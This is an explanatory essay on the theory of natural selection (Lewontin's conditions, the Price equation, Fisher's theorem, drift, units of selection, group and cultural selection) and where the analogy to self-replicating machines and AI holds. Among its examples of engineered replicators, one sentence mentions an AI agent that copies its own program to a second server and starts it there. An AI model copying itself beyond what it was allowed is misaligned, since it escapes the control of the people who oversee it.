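# Biological evolution as a model for self-replicating systems, and where the analogy to engineered machines fails

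## What does evolution by natural selection require?

Evolution by natural selection is the change in a population that results when some members leave more offspring than others because of traits they pass on. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and a year later Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* used it to explain how organs as intricate as the vertebrate eye could arise step by step without a designer. The argument doesn't require living things, and people soon applied it to machines. As Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*, the English novelist Samuel Butler was predicting by 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Philosophers and computer scientists now make similar forecasts about self-copying programs and AI systems that help build their successors.

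Such forecasts borrow from biology, so they are reliable only to the extent that machines resemble organisms in the properties that selection depends on. The theory of which properties matter is short, and most of it needs only school algebra.

### Lewontin's conditions

The most cited summary comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

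1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while all three conditions hold. "Fitness" here means the expected number of descendants relative to others in the population, not health or strength.

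Lewontin pointed out that the principles require a correlation between parent and offspring but do not require DNA to produce it. The cause could be genes, material in the cell outside the nucleus, or teaching. Selection does not require scarcity either, although Darwin reached his idea by reading Malthus on overpopulation. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

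Molecules in a test tube can also meet the conditions. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the mistaken copies replicated faster than the original and took over the mixture. A variant's fitness depends on its environment. One mutant, for example, resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes, so in 41 minutes the mutant would increase about 1,400-fold relative to the ordinary RNA. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

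Philosophers have since tightened the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that fitness itself need not be heritable. Suppose height runs in families and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones this year, but next year height makes no difference to how many offspring anyone has. The population has still become taller. Lewontin's own later versions require only that traits be heritable. Godfrey-Smith also noted that this requirement is weak, since offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation, and no absolute standard of accuracy applies. Variation does not have to be random either. Selection can work on variants that somebody produced with a goal in mind, though it then explains less of the result. Populations can therefore meet the conditions more or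 less fully, which is why Boudry and Friederich treat them as a bare minimum.

### Replicators, natural and engineered

Richard Dawkins described the same process by focusing on what gets copied. He defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three properties: longevity, fecundity and fidelity. Longevity is the survival of the type through its copies. A physical gene loses half its substance each time the cell copies it, so the sequence lasts rather than the molecule. Fecundity is the number of copies a replicator yields. Fidelity is the accuracy of the copying, without which no type would last for the other two properties to describe.

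Read literally, the definition of a replicator includes a sheet of paper in a photocopier. Evolution by natural selection also requires that differences between replicators pass to their copies and affect how often they are copied. Dawkins called a replicator "active" if it influences its own chances of being copied. A printed page is active if its contents make people more likely to copy it. Most genes influence their chances indirectly, by helping to build a body that finds food and mates. The philosopher David Hull used the word "interactor" for something, such as this body, that interacts as a whole with its environment and, by its success or failure, causes replicators to multiply at different rates.

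An engineered replicator is a designed system that makes copies of itself or causes someone else to make them. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a general theory of self-reproducing automata, and in 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson built a working model of reproduction out of train sets and electronic circuits. Computer viruses are the most familiar example. Others are a bacterium with an altered genome and an AI agent that copies its own program to a second server and starts it there. A factory able to build a second factory from raw materials would also count. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, applies Dawkins's definition and properties to physical machines of this kind. A replicator can depend on outside help to be copied, as genes do. But a system can copy itself and still not evolve. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses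 spread at different rates but have no source of new variation, so they fall short of a full Darwinian population, in which things vary, inherit variations, and reproduce at different rates because of them.

### The Price equation

Verbal conditions for evolution by natural selection can fail when the details of inheritance matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha. If tall parents have more offspring on average, and also have taller offspring on average, height still may not increase, because the tall parents with many offspring may be the ones whose offspring are short. Settling such cases requires tracking both how many offspring each parent has and what those offspring are like. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a mathematical way to do this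 in 1970.

The derivation here follows Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*. Give every parent a label $i$. Let $q_i$ be its share of the parent population and $z_i$ the value of whatever trait is of interest. Let $w_i$ be its fitness, measured so that the average is 1: if the average parent leaves 2.5 offspring and this one leaves 3, then $w_i = 1.2$. The offspring of parent $i$ then make up a share $q_i w_i$ of the next generation. Their average trait value is $z_i + \Delta z_i$, where $\Delta z_i$ is the amount by which they differ from their parent. The change in the population's average trait is the offspring average less the parent average:

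$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

Multiplying out and regrouping gives

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \Big(\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i\Big) + \sum_i q_i w_i \,\Delta z_i$$

The large bracket holds the average of $w$ times $z$, less the average of $z$. Because the average of $w$ is 1, that equals the average of the product less the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

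$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

where E stands for the average over all parents.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and zero when all parents have the same trait value or the trait is not associated with number of offspring. The remaining term, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes it as holding everything beyond selection. It includes copying errors, and would also include biased teaching or deliberate redesign. This explains Okasha's case of the tall parents, because a negative transmission term can cancel a positive selection term of the same size.

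A small example illustrates the two terms. Half the members of a population have a trait and leave 3 offspring each, while the other half lack it and leave 2 each. The trait is scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its average is its share of the population. Dividing by the mean of 2.5 offspring gives fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. The selection term is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.10$, so if every offspring matches its parent, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If a tenth of the trait-bearers' offspring lose the trait, the transmission term is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (-0.1) = -0.06$, and the share rises only to 0.54. If one in six lost it, the share would stay at 0.50, even though the bearers would still leave 50% more offspring than the others.

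Some biologists consider the equation empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who dismissed it as the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner answers that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. He concedes that the equation predicts nothing by itself. It defines selection without assuming anything about genes or bodies. This lack of content is useful when asking what carries over from organisms to machines, because the equation applies to programs as well as animals, and all the biology or engineering has to be supplied explicitly as values of $w$ and $\Delta z$.

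The equation cannot by itself predict change over successive generations. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that it tracks only averages, whereas the next step depends on the whole distribution of the trait. Predicting further change therefore requires more assumptions. If the offspring numbers of 3 and 2 and the loss of a tenth stay fixed in the example, the share climbs to 0.70 and stops, because at that level the losses in each generation equal the gains from selection. With a loss rate above one third, the trait disappears. This is a simple case of the error threshold, the copying error rate beyond which selection cannot preserve the best variant.

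### Fisher's theorem, and why mean fitness can fall

People often take evolution to mean improvement. The best mathematical support for this belief is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930 and ranked with the second law of thermodynamics. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the theorem from the Price equation in one step, by choosing fitness itself as the trait.

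Since relative fitness always averages 1, the trait has to be the plain number of offspring, $f$, with mean $\bar{f}$. Relative fitness is then $f/\bar{f}$. If there is no mutation and each offspring has the same $f$ as its parent, the transmission term is zero, and

$$\Delta \bar{f} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar{f}},\, f\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar{f}} \ge 0$$

Because a variance cannot be negative, mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising once every remaining type is equally fit. In the example without losses, offspring number has a variance of 0.25 and a mean of 2.5, so the mean should rise by $0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1$. With the trait at 0.60, the mean is indeed $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 2.6$. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that Fisher's familiar wording, in which the rate of increase equals the variance without division by the mean, applies to growth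 rates in continuous time.

All of this depends on the transmission term being zero, and inexact copying is enough to make it nonzero. In the example with a loss of one tenth, if everybody starts with the trait, mean fitness begins at its maximum of 3 and falls over the generations to 2.7. Harris describes another consequence, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". Imagine fitness as the height of a landscape with a tall, narrow peak and a lower, broad plateau. Most offspring of a type at the top of the peak mutate and land on low ground, while most offspring of types on the plateau stay on it. If mutation is frequent enough, the types on the plateau outcompete those on the peak. Harris cites experiments with evolving viruses that support this.

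Mean fitness can also fall when copying is perfect, because the offspring may live in a worse environment than their parents did. Gardner illustrates this with selfishness in *The purpose of adaptation*. As a numerical example, suppose that selfish individuals always leave one more offspring than unselfish ones, but that selfish neighbours reduce everyone's number of offspring. If a share $p$ of the population is selfish, the unselfish leave $4 - 3p$ offspring and the selfish $5 - 3p$. At $p = 0.5$ the mean is 3. Selection raises the selfish share to about 0.58, which alone would add 0.08 to mean fitness, but the extra selfishness subtracts 0.25, so the mean drops to 2.83. It keeps falling until everyone is selfish and leaves 2 offspring, whereas each member of a wholly unselfish population would leave 4. According to *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation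 and evolutionary rescue*, the geneticist Sewall Wright had already recognised that selection can lower mean fitness when the success of a type depends on how common it is.

Fisher knew this. Frank's earlier article, *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), explains that the theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes while the environment stays the same, and that Fisher attributed the rest to the "deterioration of the environment". This deterioration included the effects of selection itself and, as *Host–parasite coevolution* notes, the evolution of rival species. Fisher expected the two parts to nearly cancel. His own version also allows for sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) restates it as the change due to gene frequencies alone, with the average effect of each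 gene on fitness held constant. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, most mathematical population geneticists now accept the theorem as true but partial, and many doubt that it has much biological importance. The theorem gives no reason to expect that an evolving population of any kind will get better over time, even at leaving offspring.

### Speed

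How fast a variant spreads depends on the size of its advantage and on how long a generation takes. The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of those who have the variant to those who do not. If bearers leave 2% more offspring, the odds grow by a factor of 1.02 each generation. A variant at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and at 99% it has odds of 99 to 1, so the odds must grow 9,801-fold. That takes

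$$\frac{\ln 9801}{\ln 1.02} \approx 464 \text{ generations}$$

At roughly 28 years per human generation, 464 generations take about 13,000 years. They take 15 months for something that copies itself once a day, and less than eight hours for Spiegelman's RNA, which doubles every minute. The variant takes half of that time to rise from 1% to 50%, and an observer might well not notice it for a long while.

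A larger advantage also shortens the wait. Lewontin mentions the evening primrose, in which one type of pollen outcompetes another at fertilisation by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, the more successful type would rise from 1% to 99% in about nine generations. The figure of 464 generations assumes that the advantage stays constant throughout, which it seldom does, in nature or anywhere else.

A type can also have an advantage because it copies itself faster. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types produce two offspring per individual, so there is no selection under a definition of fitness that ignores time. Yet A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of about 1.41. If they start in equal numbers, A makes up 97% of the population after ten days. Where generations overlap, as they do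 in humans and in most programs that copy themselves at irregular intervals, the rate of increase is a safer measure of fitness than the number of offspring.

### Drift

The calculations so far apply to an infinitely large population, where a 2% advantage produces exactly 2% more offspring. In real populations, accidents also affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Drift is the change in the frequency of variants caused by chance rather than fitness.

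The usual model of how selection and chance combine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents for genes, is a lottery. Selection sets the odds, and then random draws from the pool fill the $N$ places in the next generation. A variant at frequency $p$ typically misses its expected frequency by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. In a population of 100, luck typically moves a variant at 50% by about 5 percentage points a generation, while a 2% advantage moves it by only half a point. In a population of a million, luck typically moves it by about a twentieth of a point, so the effect of selection is ten times as large.

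Even in small populations, selection pushes in the same direction every generation. Random drift alone takes on the order of $N$ generations to eliminate a variant or spread it through a whole population of $N$ individuals, while selection takes on the order of $1/s$ generations to noticeably change the frequency of a variant with advantage $s$. Drift therefore outweighs selection when $N$ is smaller than about $1/s$, which is about 50 individuals for a 2% advantage.

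Rare variants are at risk even well above that threshold. By the standard population-genetics formula, a single new copy with a 2% advantage has only about a 4% chance of taking over, however large the population. Even the variant that starts at 1% dies out about two times in three in a population of 1,000, where it begins with ten individuals. In a population of 10,000, it takes over 98% of the time. The relevant population size is the "effective" size, which reflects how many individuals contribute to the next generation and is usually well below the head count. A million installations of a program that are all copied from one master have an effective size closer to one than to a million.

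Drift also complicates the Price equation. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that the covariance is positive even if the bearers of a trait left more offspring by luck. Gardner's remedy is to use the number of offspring an individual could expect instead of the number it had. This works, but someone has to decide what information the expectation is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a population in which one type leaves 6 offspring in warm years and 4 in cold ones, while the other type does the reverse. A biologist who can forecast the weather will attribute each year's change to selection, while one who cannot may count the same change as drift.

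### Which variants arise

Selection, drift and the speed of spread all concern variants that already exist. In Fisher's case without mutation, the process ends when the fittest of the original types has taken over, and a fitter type that is absent from the population has effectively no chance of appearing. The Price equation doesn't explain where new variants come from either. It includes a term for the difference between parent and offspring, but it doesn't determine the value of that term, which depends on chemistry for DNA and on whatever changes the code for a program.

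In organisms, mutations are mostly random with respect to need, and most of those that affect fitness reduce it. Biologists can often ignore how variants are produced beyond this, because selection determines which ones persist over many generations. If an engineer or an AI system writes the new variants and predicts their effects beforehand, the choice of variants to produce can matter more than selection among them. Harris offers an extreme case in which each program in a line designs exactly one successor. Only one program is active at a time, so selection cannot act, and fitness can rise, wander or sink towards zero depending entirely on what each program designs.

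## Can organisms and human populations be treated as replicators?

Lewontin's conditions apply to "individuals", which could be genes, animals, colonies or whole societies. Any forecast depends on which of these the forecaster thinks selection preserves, because that determines whether to ask how a trait affects the copying of genes or what lets one society outlast another. Dawkins gave the best-known answer, which is that in biological evolution only genetic material is a replicator and organisms are not.

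### Dawkins's case against the organism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dawkins gave two reasons for not counting organisms as replicators. One is that sexual reproduction breaks up their genomes. Each parent passes on half of its genes, after its paired chromosomes have swapped segments. Ten generations later, a descendant carries on average about a thousandth of a given ancestor's genome, mixed with contributions from up to 1,023 other ancestors of the same generation. No descendant inherits the ancestor's whole combination of genes. A short stretch of DNA seldom gets cut, however, so it can pass intact through thousands of bodies. Dawkins accepted that the size of the replicator depends on how a species reproduces. If chromosomes never swapped segments, each whole chromosome would be a replicator, and in a species without sex the entire genome would be one.

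The other reason, which applies even to species without sex, is that changes to an organism's body mostly do not reach the next generation, whereas changes to the DNA in eggs and sperm do. A line drawn on a page appears on a photocopy of it, but a lizard that loses its tail still has offspring with tails. Biologists have found exceptions, in which chemical marks acquired during life pass to offspring along with the DNA, but these account for only a small part of the changes to a body.

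Dawkins called organisms "vehicles" for their genes. Hull's term "interactor" is broader, because "vehicle" implies a body that genes build through embryonic development and then ride in. A fast-swimming sperm cell and a beehive that survives the winter are both interactors, and a piece of DNA that biases its own copying is both an interactor and a replicator. Dawkins, who wrote in 1994 that he had coined "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it", came to think that biologists could describe selection without mentioning vehicles at all.

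### Selection without replicators

The philosophers James Griesemer and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that selection does not need replicators. The encyclopedia gives the example of two parents, of sizes 0.75 and 1. The smaller has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, and the larger has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The offspring averages are 0.85 and 0.90, so they differ by only a fifth as much as the parents do, which is a heritability of 0.2. Average size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, whereas it would have stayed at 0.875 if both parents had left the same number of offspring. Selection therefore changed the population even though copying was poor. With a heritability of 1, the rise would have been five times as large.

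A heritability of 1 does not require copying either. If the larger parent's offspring have sizes 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25, their average size equals the parent's, though none of them is the same size as the parent.

On this view, selection needs a reproducer, which makes new things of its own kind. Griesemer also required that offspring contain material from the parent and be able to develop until they can reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considered the requirement of shared material too narrow, because some viruses produce offspring that contain none of the parent's material. Griesemer replied that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the requirement, and that his own main concern was that parents cause their offspring.

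Defenders of the replicator can answer that poor copying is selection plus a lot of mutation, so replicators show what selection does when nothing else interferes. This seems right but incomplete, and it makes much of the dispute a matter of emphasis. A more serious difficulty is that whether two things count as copies depends on how closely one compares them. Two performances of a folk song are copies if only the melody matters, but different songs if the phrasing matters too. DNA has a natural unit of comparison, its sequence of chemical letters, but customs and institutions have nothing similar.

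Godfrey-Smith sorted reproducers by where the machinery of reproduction lies. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own. A collective reproducer has parts that can reproduce largely by their own means, such as the cells of a human body. A scaffolded reproducer depends on something else to reproduce it. Viruses and chromosomes, for example, depend on cells. He also placed cultural items in this category.

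*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) uses several cases to show that reproduction is hard to define. An aspen grove may contain thousands of trunks growing from one root system. Whether the aspen has reproduced thousands of times or a single plant has grown depends on whether one counts trunks or root systems. The ecologist Daniel Janzen even treated dandelions that descend from one another without sex as a single scattered plant, which he compared to a very large tree without a trunk. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits, it is similarly unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. If only the buffalo have, one could say by the same reasoning that people do not reproduce and only their cells do.

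### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith does not try to settle such cases with a definition. He scores populations on several dimensions and treats those scoring high on all of them as the paradigm of Darwinian evolution. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in a set of reviews that shares the book's title, list five:

- H is the fidelity of heredity. If it is too low, useful traits disappear faster than they can accumulate.
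- V is the abundance of variation, without which selection has nothing to work on.
- α (alpha) is the degree to which one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's. It is low for Lewontin's bacteria in plentiful broth.
- C is continuity, meaning that small changes in an organism make small differences to its fitness. Where C is low, gradual improvement is impossible, just as nobody can open a combination lock by getting closer to the right number.
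- S is the degree to which reproductive success depends on a member's own characteristics. It is low if success depends on luck or location.

Three further dimensions describe how the members reproduce. B, for bottleneck, is higher the smaller a new individual is when it starts, and highest when it starts as a single cell. G measures reproductive specialisation, the degree to which only certain parts, such as egg and sperm cells, can give rise to a new whole. I measures integration, or how much the parts depend on one another and work together. Humans score high on all three. An aspen trunk that sprouts from a root scores low on B. A buffalo herd scores low on all three, since it splits into large groups of animals that can all breed and mostly look after themselves. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives some sea anemones as an intermediate case. They form mats in which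 certain members reproduce while "warriors" fight other colonies, but the members interact only with their neighbours.

Other philosophers have proposed more dimensions, including two that matter for human groups. Dennett proposes one that runs from things that multiply to things that merely last. Boudry and Friederich, in their paper on AI and natural selection, emphasise another, which runs from traits inherited only from parents to traits that also spread between unrelated individuals.

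Clarke (2013) compares six proposed criteria for a biological individual, among them sex, bottlenecks and policing, and finds that they pick out different sets of things. The choice of criterion can therefore change a prediction. Janzen's dandelions are one individual if an individual is a fertilised egg and everything that grows from it, but every plant that grew from its own seed is an individual if a single-celled start is enough. A biologist measuring the fitness of dandelions will get different numbers depending on which criterion they use.

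### Six cases

The table applies these ideas to a range of cases, from the clearest to the most doubtful.

| Case | What gets copied | How faithfully | Parents and offspring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | The whole genome | Almost perfectly | Yes, one parent |
| Person | Genes; also language, habits and beliefs | Genes almost perfectly, their combination not at all, culture loosely | Yes, two parents, but many sources of culture |
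| Ant colony | The genes of a queen and her mates | Genes almost perfectly, colony traits roughly | Yes, through young queens |
| High-fertility religious community | Members' genes and the community's rules | Depends on how many children stay | Only where communities split |
| Firm | Routines, designs, contracts | Loosely, often between unrelated firms | Seldom |
| Nation | Language, law, institutions | Loosely, from many sources | Hardly ever |

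Of whole organisms, a bacterium comes closest to being a replicator, though Dawkins would still say that only its genome is one. A person is a reproducer and an interactor. An ant colony is also both, because young queens leave it, mate and found colonies that resemble it, even though most of its members never breed. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes honeybee colonies in the same terms.

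The Hutterites, a Christian denomination whose members share property and live in farming colonies in North America, resemble an ant colony more closely than any other human group does. They grew from about 400 people in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, almost entirely by having children. When a colony reaches roughly 150 people, it buys land elsewhere and divides its members into two balanced groups, and a lottery decides which group moves. The new colony has an identifiable parent and keeps that parent's rules. Most religious communities with large families grow without dividing in this orderly way. How faithfully such a community copies its rules depends largely on how many children stay. If each couple raises six children and a quarter of them leave, 4.5 stay and the community more than doubles in a generation, but if two thirds leave, its size stays the same. Those who leave keep their genes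 but drop the rules, so genetic inheritance separates from cultural inheritance.

Firms vary and compete, and those that fail disappear. But a successful firm usually grows instead of producing other firms, and its rivals copy its methods without being its offspring. Fairchild Semiconductor is one exception, since its former employees founded Intel and many other chip companies, which adopted some of its practices. A restaurant chain opens outlets that closely resemble one another, but the head office builds them, so each outlet is a scaffolded reproducer at best.

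Nations are even less like typical replicators. There are only about 200, and a new one usually forms through a break-up or a war of independence and bases its constitution on several models. Even if the typical state left a successor every 200 years, only 25 generations would have passed in the 5,000 years since the first states. A variant with a 2% advantage needs more than 400 generations to go from rare to nearly universal.

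### Groups that grow and groups that multiply

None of this rules out selection among groups, but the phrase covers two processes. Samir Okasha, building on work by John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler, distinguishes them by whether a group's fitness is the number of individuals it produces or the number of new groups. A tribe that grows tenfold but never divides has high fitness by the first measure and zero fitness by the second.

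The Price equation describes the first process if each group takes the place of a parent. Let $Z_k$ be the average trait in group $k$ and $W_k$ its members' average fitness. If offspring match their parents and the groups are equally large, then

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k) + \mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_k(w, z)\big)$$

The first term compares groups with each other, and the second is the average effect of selection among members of the same group.

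The two terms can have opposite signs. In the earlier example of selfishness, the selfish left $5 - 3p$ offspring and the unselfish $4 - 3p$, where $p$ was the selfish share of the population. Suppose that half of a population is selfish and that people now affect only their own group. If every group has the same mix, the selfish share rises to 58%, as before. If half of the groups are 20% selfish and the other half 80%, the selfish share rises within every group, to 24% and 87%, but falls to 49.3% in the whole population because the less selfish groups produce 50% more offspring. If each group contains only one type, the selfish share falls to 33% in one generation.

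What differs between these cases is $F$, the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Let $c$ be what an individual gains by being selfish, and $b$ what each member loses when the group goes from wholly unselfish to wholly selfish. Selfishness declines if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{F}$$

Here $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 1, so more than a third of the variation must lie between groups. In groups that stay together, selfish members become more common until the groups are all alike, so the benefit lasts only if something keeps recreating the differences.

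Rainey reports an experiment on the second process, in which groups produce groups. The experimenters filled 60 wells with equal numbers of two bacterial strains, identical except that one glows red and the other green, so that an even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities, used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grows slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. The mixture survived when they instead chose the yellowest communities, because selection among communities outweighed selection among cells.

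The bacteria had no means of reproducing as a community, so the experimenters supplied one. Rainey calls such outside support "ecological scaffolding" and thinks it can occur in nature. For example, bacteria in a pond might form a mat around each of several reeds. When a mat grows heavy and sinks, cells from another mat recolonise its reed, so mats have parents and offspring simply because the reeds stand apart. Cells that make longer-lasting mats then do better, even if they divide more slowly. The mats may evolve their own way of producing the cells that disperse, and would then no longer need the reeds to keep them separate.

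### How the parts stop competing

Biologists call the appearance of a new level of reproducer a major transition in individuality. Genes joined into chromosomes, two simple cells merged into the complex cell of animals and plants, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. In each case, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce mainly as parts of a whole. Competition among the parts had to stay low enough not to ruin the whole, and several mechanisms limit it.

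A single-cell bottleneck is the simplest way to limit genetic differences within a body. The roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body all descend from one fertilised egg, so they begin with the same genes. Nearly all genetic variation therefore lies between bodies, and $F$ is close to 1. If a body grew from a random handful of its parents' cells, it would inherit the genetic differences among them, and the fastest-dividing cells would gain at the expense of the others in every generation.

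Early in embryonic development, many animals, including humans, also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a later mutation that makes a liver cell divide faster cannot reach the next generation. Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that the germ line separates early for this reason. Plants manage without this separation, so it cannot be essential. Godfrey-Smith points out that the branches of an old oak may have diverged hundreds of years ago, and each produces pollen and ovules carrying its own mutations. Plant cells have rigid walls and stay where they are, which may limit the harm a fast-dividing cell can do.

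Genes within a body can also compete to get into its eggs or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces these, normally gives each of a gene's two copies an equal chance. A rare variant that got into 90% of its carriers' eggs and sperm instead of 50% would spread even if it reduced their number of offspring by 40%, because it would still be passed on $1.8 \times 0.6 = 1.08$ times as often as an ordinary variant. In house mice, males with one copy of a block of genes called the t haplotype can pass it to 90% or more of their offspring. Mice with two copies often die before birth, and the males that survive are sterile. Genes elsewhere in the genome are also passed on less when carriers have fewer offspring, and they gain nothing from the bias, so selection favours any of them that restore equal chances. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority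 prevents a few members from profiting at the others' expense.

Insect colonies need other ways to limit reproductive conflict, because their members are not genetically identical. Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs, a behaviour called worker policing, which kinship helps to explain. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son is $1/8 + 1/(4n)$, where $n$ is the number of males with which the queen mated. With one mate this is 0.375, so workers would favour each other's sons over the queen's. With ten mates it is 0.15, and a gene for destroying other workers' eggs can spread. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

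Godfrey-Smith says that mechanisms like these "de-Darwinize" the parts. The cells of a body remain a population that could evolve, but they score low on S because whether a cell leaves descendants in the next generation depends mostly on its position in the body. Some competition between cells also benefits the body. During an infection, certain immune cells mutate at a very high rate, and those that best recognise the invader multiply, though these adaptations die with the body.

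Cancer occurs when the suppression fails. A mutation that lets a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop becomes more common inside the body, even if it eventually kills the body. The tumour normally dies with its host, but Rainey (2026) notes exceptions in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish suffer from cancers whose cells pass from one animal to another. These cancers have outlived the animals in which they began and evolve as parasites.

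A human body is therefore a clear unit of selection. Its cells start out alike, and almost none can leave lasting descendants except through a new body. A nation's citizens, by contrast, have children of their own, can emigrate, and differ genetically from one another almost as much as from foreigners. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that differences between neighbouring countries account for only about 0.5% of their combined genetic variation. By the condition above, competition between nations would reduce a genetic tendency to selfishness only if the tendency harmed compatriots about 200 times as much as it benefited the person who had it.

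### Cultural group selection

Cultural group selection is the hypothesis that competition between groups has spread customs that help the group, such as punishing cheats or fighting for non-relatives. For culture, Bell and his colleagues estimated that about 8% of variation lies between neighbouring countries, based on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. At that level, the ratio of cost to gain has to exceed only about 12.

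The main advocates of cultural group selection, among them Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, argue that culture keeps groups different in ways that genes cannot. Immigrants bring their genes with them, but they or their children tend to adopt local customs, because people conform to the majority and punish those who don't. A group can also disappear without its members dying. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, in what is now South Sudan, greatly expanded their territory by taking land from the Dinka. They also absorbed many Dinka, who then lived as Nuer, so Nuer customs spread faster than Nuer genes.

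Critics answer that this is a loose use of "selection". Steven Pinker, in his essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), argued that successful societies mostly expand rather than copy themselves, and that their customs often come from deliberate planning. Rainey similarly compares the replacement of one society by another to the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones in Britain, an ecological change in which neither population reproduces as a unit. Customs also spread between groups by imitation, and a custom that people copy because it benefits them can spread without group competition. Group competition is also slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from records of New Guinea societies that between 2% and 31% of groups broke up in each generation. At such rates a useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its alternatives.

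Separating Okasha's two processes resolves much of this disagreement. The evidence makes it plausible that some customs spread because the groups that had them grew or absorbed other groups, but it gives little support to the idea that societies reproduce. Some biologists nevertheless hold that societies are, or are becoming, individuals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed human group together with its culture, which they call a "sociont", has been a higher-level unit for at least half a million years. Another contributor, Carmel, speculates that whole societies are gradually turning into crude organisms.

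Rainey considers how a government could put human groups under selection. It could assign people to groups, forbid marriage and migration between them, and make the successful groups split and replace the others. The selection would last only as long as someone enforced the rules, since individuals would gain by breaking them. He sees a negligible chance that the groups would come to maintain such a system themselves.

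### People and AI devices as one unit

Rainey thinks a union of people with AI is much easier to bring about, because it resembles the merger of two different cells and does not require anyone to give up having children. Phones already influence whom people meet, how they look after their health and where they travel, so they probably affect how many children people have. Phones do not reproduce, but their contents can be copied. Suppose the law required everyone to have an AI device and parents to pass on what their device had learned to a new device for each child. Each person-device pair would then have parent and offspring pairs, and selection could act on these pairs.

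For natural selection to act on pairs of a person and a device, the pairs must differ from one another, the interaction between person and device must affect how many children the person has, and the child's pair must resemble the parents' pair. The device does not have to build copies of itself or become part of human biology. Rainey expects that people would grow more dependent on their devices over the generations, until the arrangement no longer needed a law. He favours inheritance from one parent only, as with mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, because the device contents from two parents could conflict. He also warns that governments or religious groups could, for their own ends, alter what parents pass on.

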